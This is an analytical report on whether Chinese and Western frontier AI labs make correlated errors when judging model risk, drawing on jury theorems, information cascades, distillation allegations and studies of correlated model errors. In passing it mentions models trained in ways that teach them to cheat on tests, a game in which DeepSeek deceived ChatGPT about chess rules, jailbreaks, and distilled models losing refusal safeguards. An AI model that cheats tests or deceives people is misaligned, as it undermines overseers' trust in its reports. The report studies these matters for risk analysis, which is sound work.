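# Do Chinese and Western frontier AI labs judge risk independently?

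## What would count as an independent judgment of risk, and why does it matter?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a lab releases a new model, it has to assess how dangerous the model could be, and much depends on the lab's own judgment. The model might help someone break into a power company's computers or make a pathogen. People might also lose control of it, meaning that it acts against their intentions and they cannot reliably stop it.

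Most of the leading labs are in the United States and China. The main Western developers are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the French company Mistral. The Chinese labs that matter most here are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; the Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company; and two Beijing start-ups, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. These four have released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models.

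When Chinese and Western labs both conclude that some kind of model is safe enough to release, whether those conclusions count as two independent judgments depends on how the labs' mistakes are related.

### Independence is about errors

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns jurors who vote independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. The larger the jury, the more likely its majority is to be right, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the jury grows. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) asked what "independently" has to mean for this to hold. The theorem requires that, for someone who already knows the truth, one juror's vote carries no further information about another's. The votes can still be correlated, because competent jurors at the trial of a guilty man will mostly vote "guilty", which makes one vote a good clue to the next for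 anyone who doesn't know the truth.

In the rest of this report, two AI labs judge a risk independently if their errors are uncorrelated given how dangerous the model really is. Someone who knew the true danger, and then learned that OpenAI had underestimated it, would be no better at guessing whether DeepSeek had underestimated it too.

On this definition, agreement between two labs says little about whether they judge independently. Suppose each lab correctly judges whether a model is dangerous 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 82% of models, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they instead share every error, they will agree on all models and both be wrong on 10%. An observer who counts only agreements could easily attribute the difference to the labs' skill. How often both labs are wrong about the same model is better evidence, but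 measuring it requires knowing which models are actually dangerous, and nobody knows that for a catastrophe that has not happened.

Disagreement between labs does not prove that they judge risk independently. Social psychologists distinguish independence from anticonformity, which is deliberate opposition to a group. *The impact of anticonformity on the diffusion of innovation* (Abramiuk-Szurlej, 2025) uses this distinction in a simulation of how new products spread. An independent agent decides without looking at its neighbours, while an anticonformist looks at several neighbours and, if they are unanimous, does the opposite. *Inflexibility and independence* (2015), a physics paper on a related model, quotes the psychologist Willis's remark that anticonformity, just like conformity, is "pure dependent behavior".

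A lab that called a danger exaggerated only because its foreign rivals had warned of it would add no information about the danger, since anyone could predict its statement from theirs. In Abramiuk-Szurlej's simulation, anticonformists even speed up the early spread of an innovation, because the people they oppose have not yet adopted it. A lab might likewise release a kind of model because the others are holding back, and to outsiders this would look like independent judgment.

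Two labs can also make the same mistakes without communicating. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunshine making every juror lenient, so that the jurors' errors are correlated even though none has influenced another. Shared evidence has the same effect. In another of their examples, a team of doctors must judge whether a woman is pregnant, and the test they all rely on gives a rare false negative. Adding more doctors who read the same test does not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of the jury theorem for situations like this, where some problems come with misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence was not misleading, rather than certainty.

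### Estimate, tolerance and incentive

Outsiders usually see a lab's judgment only through its decisions, and a decision reflects several things. For example, if a model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Lab A might give it to a small group of testers while Lab B might publish the weights. At least three explanations would fit these facts.

In one scenario, the labs have different risk estimates. Lab A puts the chance that open release leads to a major attack within a year at 10%, and Lab B puts it at 1%. Both would release at any risk below 3%, so only Lab B would go ahead. Their disagreement is factual, and at least one of them is wrong.

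The labs could also have the same estimate, 5%, but different risk tolerances. Suppose Lab A's limit is 3% and Lab B's is 8%, perhaps because Lab B cares more about the small companies that could use the model to find security flaws in their own systems. More testing would lead the labs to the same decision only if it moved their shared estimate below 3% or above 8%.

Alternatively, both labs may estimate 5%, and both would stop at 3% if they considered only harms and benefits to the world. Lab B publishes anyway because its investors want to see users and a competitor is about to release something similar. The labs differ in their incentives, meaning the reward or penalty each receives for the decision itself. Without the competitor, Lab B would hold the model back.

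When two labs act differently, only a difference in their risk estimates is evidence about the danger itself. If Lab B's engineers arrived at 1% by running a test that Lab A never thought of, Lab A has a reason to revise its own figure. If Lab B accepts more risk, Lab A learns something about Lab B's values, and if Lab B is afraid of a competitor, Lab A learns something about the market. Labs that act alike may not share an estimate either. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lists several other causes of uniform behaviour, including sanctions on people who deviate, payoffs that rise when others make the same choice, and a preference for conformity.

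The three things are harder to separate inside a company than in theory. A team that needs to launch may read an ambiguous test result favorably, so its incentive affects its estimate. This makes estimates harder to interpret, but the three things are still distinct.

### What a second group of labs adds

Suppose someone wants the best available estimate of a danger and averages the estimates of *n* labs. Each estimate has an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two labs have the same correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance of the average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of a single estimate. For *m* fully independent labs it would be 1/*m* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

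*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on what dependent sources can add tend to be very low. Their general result underlies this kind of calculation.

If the errors of five Western labs have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or 1.47 independent judges. If five Chinese labs whose errors also have a correlation of 0.6 among themselves are added, the ten labs form 45 pairs, 20 between labs on the same side and 25 between a Western lab and a Chinese one. *r* then becomes the average correlation over all 45 pairs.

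| Labs in the pool | Correlation within each side | Correlation across the sides | Effective number of judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 Western | 0.6 | (none) | 1.47 |
| 5 Western, 5 Chinese | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 5 Western, 5 Chinese | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.04 |
| 5 Western, 5 Chinese | 0.6 | 0 | 2.94 |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the 0.6 correlation is not a measurement. If Chinese labs' errors correlate with Western labs' errors as strongly as Western labs' errors correlate with each other, five more assessments add the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent judge, and no number of further labs of this kind could take the total past 1.67. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, the same five labs double the evidence. Even one Chinese lab would then raise the Western pool from 1.47 to 2.00, a larger gain than five labs provide at a correlation of 0.6.

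The closest measurements are of AI models' answers, not their developers' risk judgments. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

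Models from developers in different countries still made correlated errors in Kohli's panel. One of the three most strongly correlated pairs was a Chinese model from DeepSeek and a European model from Mistral, with a correlation of 0.56.

Other studies of this kind find the same loss, though its size varies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight models are worth 3.51 independent judges when choosing the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, comes closest to the two-group example above. Its 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, were together worth about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for an existing model, but less than a fully independent judge would have.

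*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that panels improved when models ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy replaced some of the top six, because the strong models' judgments duplicated each other. By analogy, an assessment from a Chinese lab that puts less into safety testing could be less accurate than a Western one and still be useful, as long as it was better than a guess and had different errors. The analogy may not hold very far, since all these studies use short questions with fixed answers, and assessing a catastrophic risk is a very different task.

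### When one lab can act alone

Pooling requires someone to collect the judgments before anyone acts, but each lab decides for itself. Once a lab has published a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, it cannot recall the copies.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what goes wrong in this situation. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everybody. In the general case, several agents can each take a step alone. Each wants what is best for all and makes its own estimate of the step's value, with some random error. A harmful step will still happen if just one agent overestimates its value by enough. If each of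 *N* agents has a probability *p* of making that mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several agents can take a step alone, because the agent with the highest estimate of the step's value then decides for everyone. This can happen even if no one is greedy and no one's estimate is biased. Bostrom and colleagues call it the obverse of the jury theorem, because as a group grows, the average of its independent estimates gets closer to the truth while the highest gets further above it. In their model, when the step's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the agents' estimation error, a single agent mistakenly takes the step about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

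If ten labs each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model (again an illustrative number) and they err independently, the formula gives a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one releases it. If the labs form two groups, Western and Chinese, and labs within a group always make the same decision but the two groups err independently, the chance is 19% (1 − 0.9^2). If all ten labs always make the same decision, the chance is 10%.

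Independence thus helps when people pool the labs' judgments but hurts when any lab can act alone. A group of Chinese labs whose errors were unrelated to Western ones would be the most valuable addition to a panel of advisers, but it would also be a second way for the dangerous model to be released. However, the expected number of wrong releases is one in all three cases, because when ten labs err together, all ten release. Correlation therefore reduces harm only to the extent that the first release does most of the damage, which is roughly true for open weights but not for harms that grow with each additional product on the market.

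Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence first. They can leave the decision to the group, for instance by a vote, while keeping their own opinions, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Or each can raise its threshold for acting, because its own view only makes a difference when everyone else is more pessimistic. In their model, the best threshold is an estimated value of 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two agents and 1 for four. A lab that holds back a model may therefore still consider it harmless on balance. It may have raised its threshold because it knows how many others could make the same mistake, without changing its estimate.

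"The Unilateralist's Curse" makes two points that apply especially to labs in different countries. First, obeying national law does not remove the curse when the effects cross borders, because the country with the most optimistic estimate is the one most likely to permit the step. Second, a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the whole enterprise was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. Everyone who runs a frontier lab, in Hangzhou or San Francisco, has already decided that frontier models are worth building. If that is an error, both sides would share it before any testing starts.

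The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse is harmful, drawing on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues. They accept that, if one checks their principle against history, much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks who ignored the consensus. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. They suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. The historical record is relevant to how often a lone actor is right, but it does not change the arithmetic for a model that really is dangerous, as the release example assumes. Ellsberg is also not much of a guide, because a leaked document is too different from a downloadable hacking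 tool.

### Following the lab ahead

The 65% figure assumes that every lab judges risk independently. In practice, labs release models one after another, and each can see what the previous ones did. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed how quickly this can end independent judgment, even among perfectly rational people with no wish to conform.

In the basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal about which it is, correct with probability *p*, and sees the choices of everyone earlier but not their signals. If the people are AI labs, adopting means releasing, and the signal is a lab's own safety test. The first lab follows its test. If the second lab's test agrees with the first lab's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, it has one piece of evidence on each side and tosses a coin. Now suppose both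 labs release, and the third lab's test points to danger. The two releases together outweigh one test, so the third lab releases too, as it would have whatever its test had shown. The fourth lab therefore learns nothing from the third lab's choice, so it is in the same position and also releases.

This is an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each actor sensibly ignores its own evidence and therefore adds none for those who follow. A cascade can just as easily lead everyone to hold back. Cascades form quickly. Even when the private signals are almost worthless, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten decisions is under 0.1%. For tests that give the right answer 70% of the time, the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues imply that about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice. If all the results were shared, a majority vote over eleven such tests would be wrong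 about 8% of the time.

Labs can avoid a cascade by sharing their test results. A later lab that sees only that others have released a model learns very little after the second release. If it also sees their test results, each result adds evidence, and enough bad ones will reverse the trend. Cascades are also fragile because everyone in them knows how little evidence they rest on, so new public information or a later lab with a better test can end one. Real labs don't fit the pure model, because many of them publish some evaluation results with their models and because they differ in what they stand to gain. But if a lab's case for releasing a model is essentially that similar models are already out, its stated reasoning is that of a lab in a cascade.

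### Four checks

We cannot compute the correlation between two labs' errors about catastrophic risk, because we lack catastrophes to check their judgments against. But we can look at what would cause those errors to correlate. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that if no opinion influences another, the opinions are independent given their common causes. So if two labs shared no causes of error and did not influence each other, their errors would be uncorrelated. This suggests four things to look for in the following chapters.

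The labs should have separate evidence. If both rely on the same incident reports or public test questions, they are like the doctors with the faulty pregnancy test. A lab adds evidence if it has run its own experiments on its own model with questions the other side has not seen.

Labs that judge risk independently should use separate methods, because the same procedure can produce the same blind spot even with different data. Chinese labs work with many techniques that Western labs published. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives a rough idea of the size of the effect in models. Judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for pairs of different models. Different methods reduced the overlap but did not remove it, so a lab with its own methods can still share errors with others for reasons that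 nobody has identified.

Each lab should have reached its conclusion before hearing the other's, and dates can help show whether it did. If a Chinese lab wrote its risk assessment before a Western lab announced its own, the Chinese assessment is independent, whatever it concludes. An assessment that the Chinese lab wrote afterwards may be a copy or a rebuttal, so it should count as independent only if it includes some evidence of its own.

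Lastly, the labs should have different incentives. Like the weather in the jury example, commercial pressure can bias everyone at once for reasons unrelated to the facts. Two labs under different governments may both lose customers if they delay a launch, which would incline both to find their models safe. Their errors are more likely to differ where their incentives do. A lab's judgment is most credible when it goes against the lab's own interest, as when a company that makes its money by releasing models reports that one is too dangerous to release.

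## How much do Chinese and Western labs share before they judge anything?

A Chinese lab and a Western lab can work privately and still draw on many of the same sources. They read each other's papers, download each other's open models and train on each other's outputs, sometimes without permission. Researchers change employers, and experts on both sides read the same safety literature.

Through this contact, a Chinese lab can read a Western paper that reports a real danger and improve its own risk estimate. But if the paper is wrong, both labs make the same mistake, like the doctors who relied on the same pregnancy test. For each channel, it therefore matters whether the receiving lab gets findings it can check, or habits and assumptions it adopts without checking.

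### Methods and open weights

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many Chinese labs at first also built their models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

The borrowing soon went both ways. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That month, 63% of the new models adapted from existing ones and posted there were based on Chinese models. Design ideas also spread, including the mixture-of-experts design. A model of this kind contains many sub-networks but saves computing power by running only a few of them for each piece of text. The French lab Mistral used this design before DeepSeek released what Meinhardt and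 colleagues call a particularly effective version.

When labs share training methods, one lab's findings can apply to the others, but they can also all miss the same things. Suppose a lab in San Francisco discovers that a certain kind of training teaches models to cheat on their tests. That is evidence about any model trained the same way, including one in Hangzhou. But if every lab trained its models that way, none would have a differently trained model for comparison, and they might wrongly conclude that all capable models cheat.

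Open weights are the best way for labs to get evidence about each other's models. A lab that doubts another lab's safety claims can download the model and run its own tests, whereas with a closed model it depends on the access the developer allows. But developers rarely publish the training data. A Western start-up that builds on Qwen can check for the problems it thinks of, but it may also inherit problems from data it has never seen.

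### Distillation: what is alleged and what is shown

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February of distilling its Claude models: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai company. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, just over 150,000, or about 1%.

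Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that other companies in the industry saw the same actors on their own platforms. In June it accused Alibaba of similar conduct, as Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

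In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) widened the charge. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Shanghai company StepFun had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of the firms' development strategy and claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to the same advisory, Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning.

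Beijing rejected the charge the next day. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry calls the charge baseless, describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accuses Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

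Shepard reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic describes its attribution method but published no logs with its accusation, and in the same post it uses the accusation to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They say the company drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may mean later versions with the same names, but then their dates for the campaign are wrong. Their list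 for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

There is good evidence that AI companies train on their competitors' outputs, and not only in China. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's output (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The dispute is over how much Chinese labs did it and whether they broke rules. The rules matter in court, but a model that learned a mistake from Claude has that mistake whether or not its developer followed them.

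### What a distilled model could inherit

What a student model learns from its teacher depends on what the developer asks the teacher. Anthropic says the three campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, so a student would be most likely to pick up those skills. It would also learn the teacher's wrong answers unless the developer could catch them.

Standards can transfer as well. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. This made Claude a reward model, meaning that the student model is trained to produce answers Claude scores highly. If Claude's scores don't penalize a kind of error, the training may reward it, so this is the alleged practice most likely to pass on a blind spot.

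Safeguards transfer less easily. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. This is plausible because a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains refusals, and a developer collecting working code has little reason to include any. Distillation also doesn't copy the filters that screen what users send and receive, because they are separate from the teacher model.

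A developer that trains a student model on a teacher model's answers doesn't have to adopt the teacher's values. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help it meet Chinese censorship standards.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much of a teacher model's error passes to its student. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 teacher-student pairs and 15 language tasks, and also trained each student on the correct answers for comparison. On test questions that the teacher got wrong but the comparison model got right, the students trained on the teacher's answers were right 71.9% of the time,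 so they did not simply copy its mistakes. Where the teacher was right and the comparison model wrong, these students were right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge taken from the teacher.

These student models were larger than their teachers and probably had more knowledge of their own to rely on. If a Chinese lab distilled Claude, the teacher would be stronger than the student, so the student might correct fewer of Claude's errors.

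Western tests of Claude's skills are therefore fairly good evidence of what a model distilled from Claude might be able to do, but poor evidence of how it would respond to a request for help with an attack.

### Do the models make the same mistakes?

If the two sides share so much, their models should make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

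When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first leaderboard, agreement also rose by more than 5 points when either model was one standard deviation more accurate, a larger effect than coming from the same company.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance:

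*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*κ* measures how much more often two models give the same answer than two independent models with the same accuracies would. A *κ* of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a *κ* of 1 means complete overlap. One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. *κ* was higher in the more accurate bands. Comparing across developers removes the effect of companies distilling their own models, but not the effect of companies distilling each other's.

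The trend implies that as Chinese models approach the Western frontier, their errors will become more like those of Western models, perhaps even without further contact. Goel and colleagues did not establish what causes the trend, but they found it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They suspect that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) directly compares Chinese and Western models. The researchers gave 25 models open-ended tasks such as writing a motto, converted each response into numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar these were on a scale where 1 is identical. Responses from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had an average similarity of 0.81 to those from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 to those from Qwen-Max, another Chinese model. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases,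 DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on AI-generated text as possible causes, but say the question needs further work.

These numbers are less striking than they look, because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but nobody has compared those pairs with a matched set of human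 answers.

Similar wording is also a poor predictor of shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared all 703 pairs among 38 models on ten sets of test questions. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, then corrected for chance with the formula above. Pairs whose free-form writing was most similar in meaning had an average *κ* of 0.141, and the least similar pairs had 0.139. The 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o is therefore very weak evidence about whether they would fail the same question.

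Tieman and Markou had more success with a measure based on file compression. If two models' texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the texts share patterns, regardless of their meaning. The average *κ* was 0.167 for the most similar pairs on this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs made the same errors more often than chance would explain.

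One test, *CIBuzzBench* (2026), did find a difference that roughly follows the national divide. Models had to choose the English equivalent of a piece of Chinese internet slang. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they mostly picked an expression with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. Literal translations more easily misled DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 when the instructions were in English. The task is narrow, but the results suggest that Chinese models may make different errors from Western ones on material where language and culture matter.

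By contrast, all nine models in Kohli's panel, which included models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. In about half of the mistakes on those questions, the models saw a contradiction between two sentences where there was none.

Forecasting is closer to what a risk assessor does, since it means giving a probability for something uncertain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. The study included no Chinese model, so it doesn't measure the correlation between Chinese and Western models.

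### Similar models, different people

People who build similar models may still judge risk differently. A model's answer to a quiz question comes from its training, while a lab's risk estimate depends on which tests people choose to run and how worrying they find the results. Two teams could examine the same downloaded model and disagree about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The correlations above are therefore not estimates of *r*, the correlation between labs' errors.

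Similar models could still affect the labs' judgments. If the models really are alike, they share some dangers, and two labs that report the same danger may both report it because it is real.

The other way is through grading. Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because people are too slow. Goel and colleagues found that such graders favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. In their example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test they scored 41% and 51%. A lab that uses another lab's model, or a model distilled from it, to mark its safety tests could overlook the same failures as the other lab, even if the two never discuss them.

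### People and shared reading

Papers describe what worked. Researchers who change employers also bring some of what they know about which experiments failed, which warning signs turned out to be false alarms, and how their last employer interpreted an ambiguous result.

The best-known recent case is Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese internet company Tencent in 2025. He is known for ReAct, a method many AI agents now build on, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. A researcher in his position could bring unpublished evidence, though confidentiality agreements limit what they may share and their knowledge goes out of date. They could also bring their old lab's sense of which dangers are serious, which their new colleagues would find harder to check than a method. This one move does not show that Tencent judges risk as OpenAI does.

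Shared reading is easier to trace. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, discusses a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that advises the industry ministry. The report's four authors have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries, including the one in charge of the police. The report cites a German research centre's work on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), Stanford University's annual AI Index, and a list of ten critical weaknesses in language models from OWASP, an international software security group.

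A Chinese lab can repeat the German jailbreak experiments on its own model, and if they work, it has evidence of its own. The list of ten weaknesses is mainly a guide to what to look for, so everyone who follows it may miss the weaknesses it omits. ChinAI notes that a report from Tencent's research institute highlighted the same list. Two Chinese institutions that worry about the same ten weaknesses may therefore be relying on one Western document.

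Weak evidence can also spread between China and the West. The CAICT report mentions a game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules of chess had changed, and won after a series of illegal moves. According to ChinAI, an American chess channel on YouTube covered the match, and the report is probably mistaken in calling it Chinese chess. The game is an amusing story about deception by an AI system, but a single game is not a measurement, even when a government think tank cites it.

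Experts from both sides also write assessments together. The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. Chinese and Western scientists also agreed on several red lines at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

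Joint work like this can produce better estimates than either side would reach alone, because the participants can challenge each other's evidence before they sign. But if a Chinese lab and a Western lab both cite the report, they are citing the same assessment. The report records the participants' final views, not their initial ones, so a reader cannot tell whether the two groups reached the same view separately or one persuaded the other. Many of the participants are also academics, so their agreement is weak evidence about what engineers inside the labs believe.

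### Arriving later

In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese labs had trailed the American frontier in capability by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

The gap is smaller on other measures. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in December 2025 the best models from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu were tied for first place with the top American models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. But users may not ask hard enough questions to distinguish the strongest models, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings.

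If the distillation allegations are true, the delay in learning from a new Western model may be shorter still. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, it finished doing so by early September at the latest. Training on those outputs would not make Kimi K3 as capable as Fable 5.

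A lab that releases a model later has more evidence for judging its risk. After seven months, a Chinese lab can see whether criminals have misused a comparable Western model, which jailbreaks worked and whether the developer had to add restrictions. The developer had none of this evidence when it made its own decision. By studying it, a Chinese lab could estimate the risk better than the developer did, although the two estimates would no longer be independent.

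If a lab learns only that others went ahead, it risks joining an information cascade. A closed Western release is also a poor precedent for publishing weights. OpenAI can watch how people use a closed model, ban accounts and add filters after release, but a lab that publishes weights can't do any of this for the copies people run themselves. Seven months without serious incidents from a closed model are some evidence that its skills are less dangerous than people feared, but much weaker evidence that the same skills would be safe without those controls.

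### What keeps the sides apart

Several barriers limit the sharing, and they mostly stop test results and inside knowledge rather than published methods.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Meinhardt and colleagues link this to Chinese labs' preference for mixture-of-experts models and other designs that save computing power. The controls have thus pushed Chinese engineers to develop their own methods, but DeepSeek published its design, so Western labs could adopt it too. Scarce chips may also leave Chinese labs less computing power for safety tests, which would make their risk estimates less accurate but no more independent.

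Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. This limits distillation, but it also prevents Chinese safety researchers from openly testing one of the leading Western models. Help Net Security reports that the US agencies advise companies to vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of the reasoning they show, or switch these users to weaker models without telling them. A Chinese researcher who reached Claude through a reseller could then unknowingly test the wrong model.

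Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. If American labs exchange more information with each other and less with Chinese labs, their errors may become more correlated with each other and less correlated with Chinese labs' errors. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, a Chinese opinion would then be worth more relative to another American one, provided the Chinese lab still has enough evidence to make a good estimate.

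Both sides also keep some safety work unpublished. Labs have reasons to withhold results that could help attackers or competitors, and other labs can't learn about risks from an unpublished result or repeat its errors. Public benchmarks can also become narrower. The safety benchmark that CAICT launched in April 2024 included tests of whether models seek power, but ChinAI reports that the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

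Research passes between the two languages mostly from English to Chinese. The CAICT report cites English-language research, but English-speaking readers had to wait for Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, to translate the slides, and he asked for volunteers to help with the full report. Ding follows the subject closely and still says he learned a lot from it. A Chinese safety finding could therefore be independent of Western work and remain unknown to the Western labs it might help.

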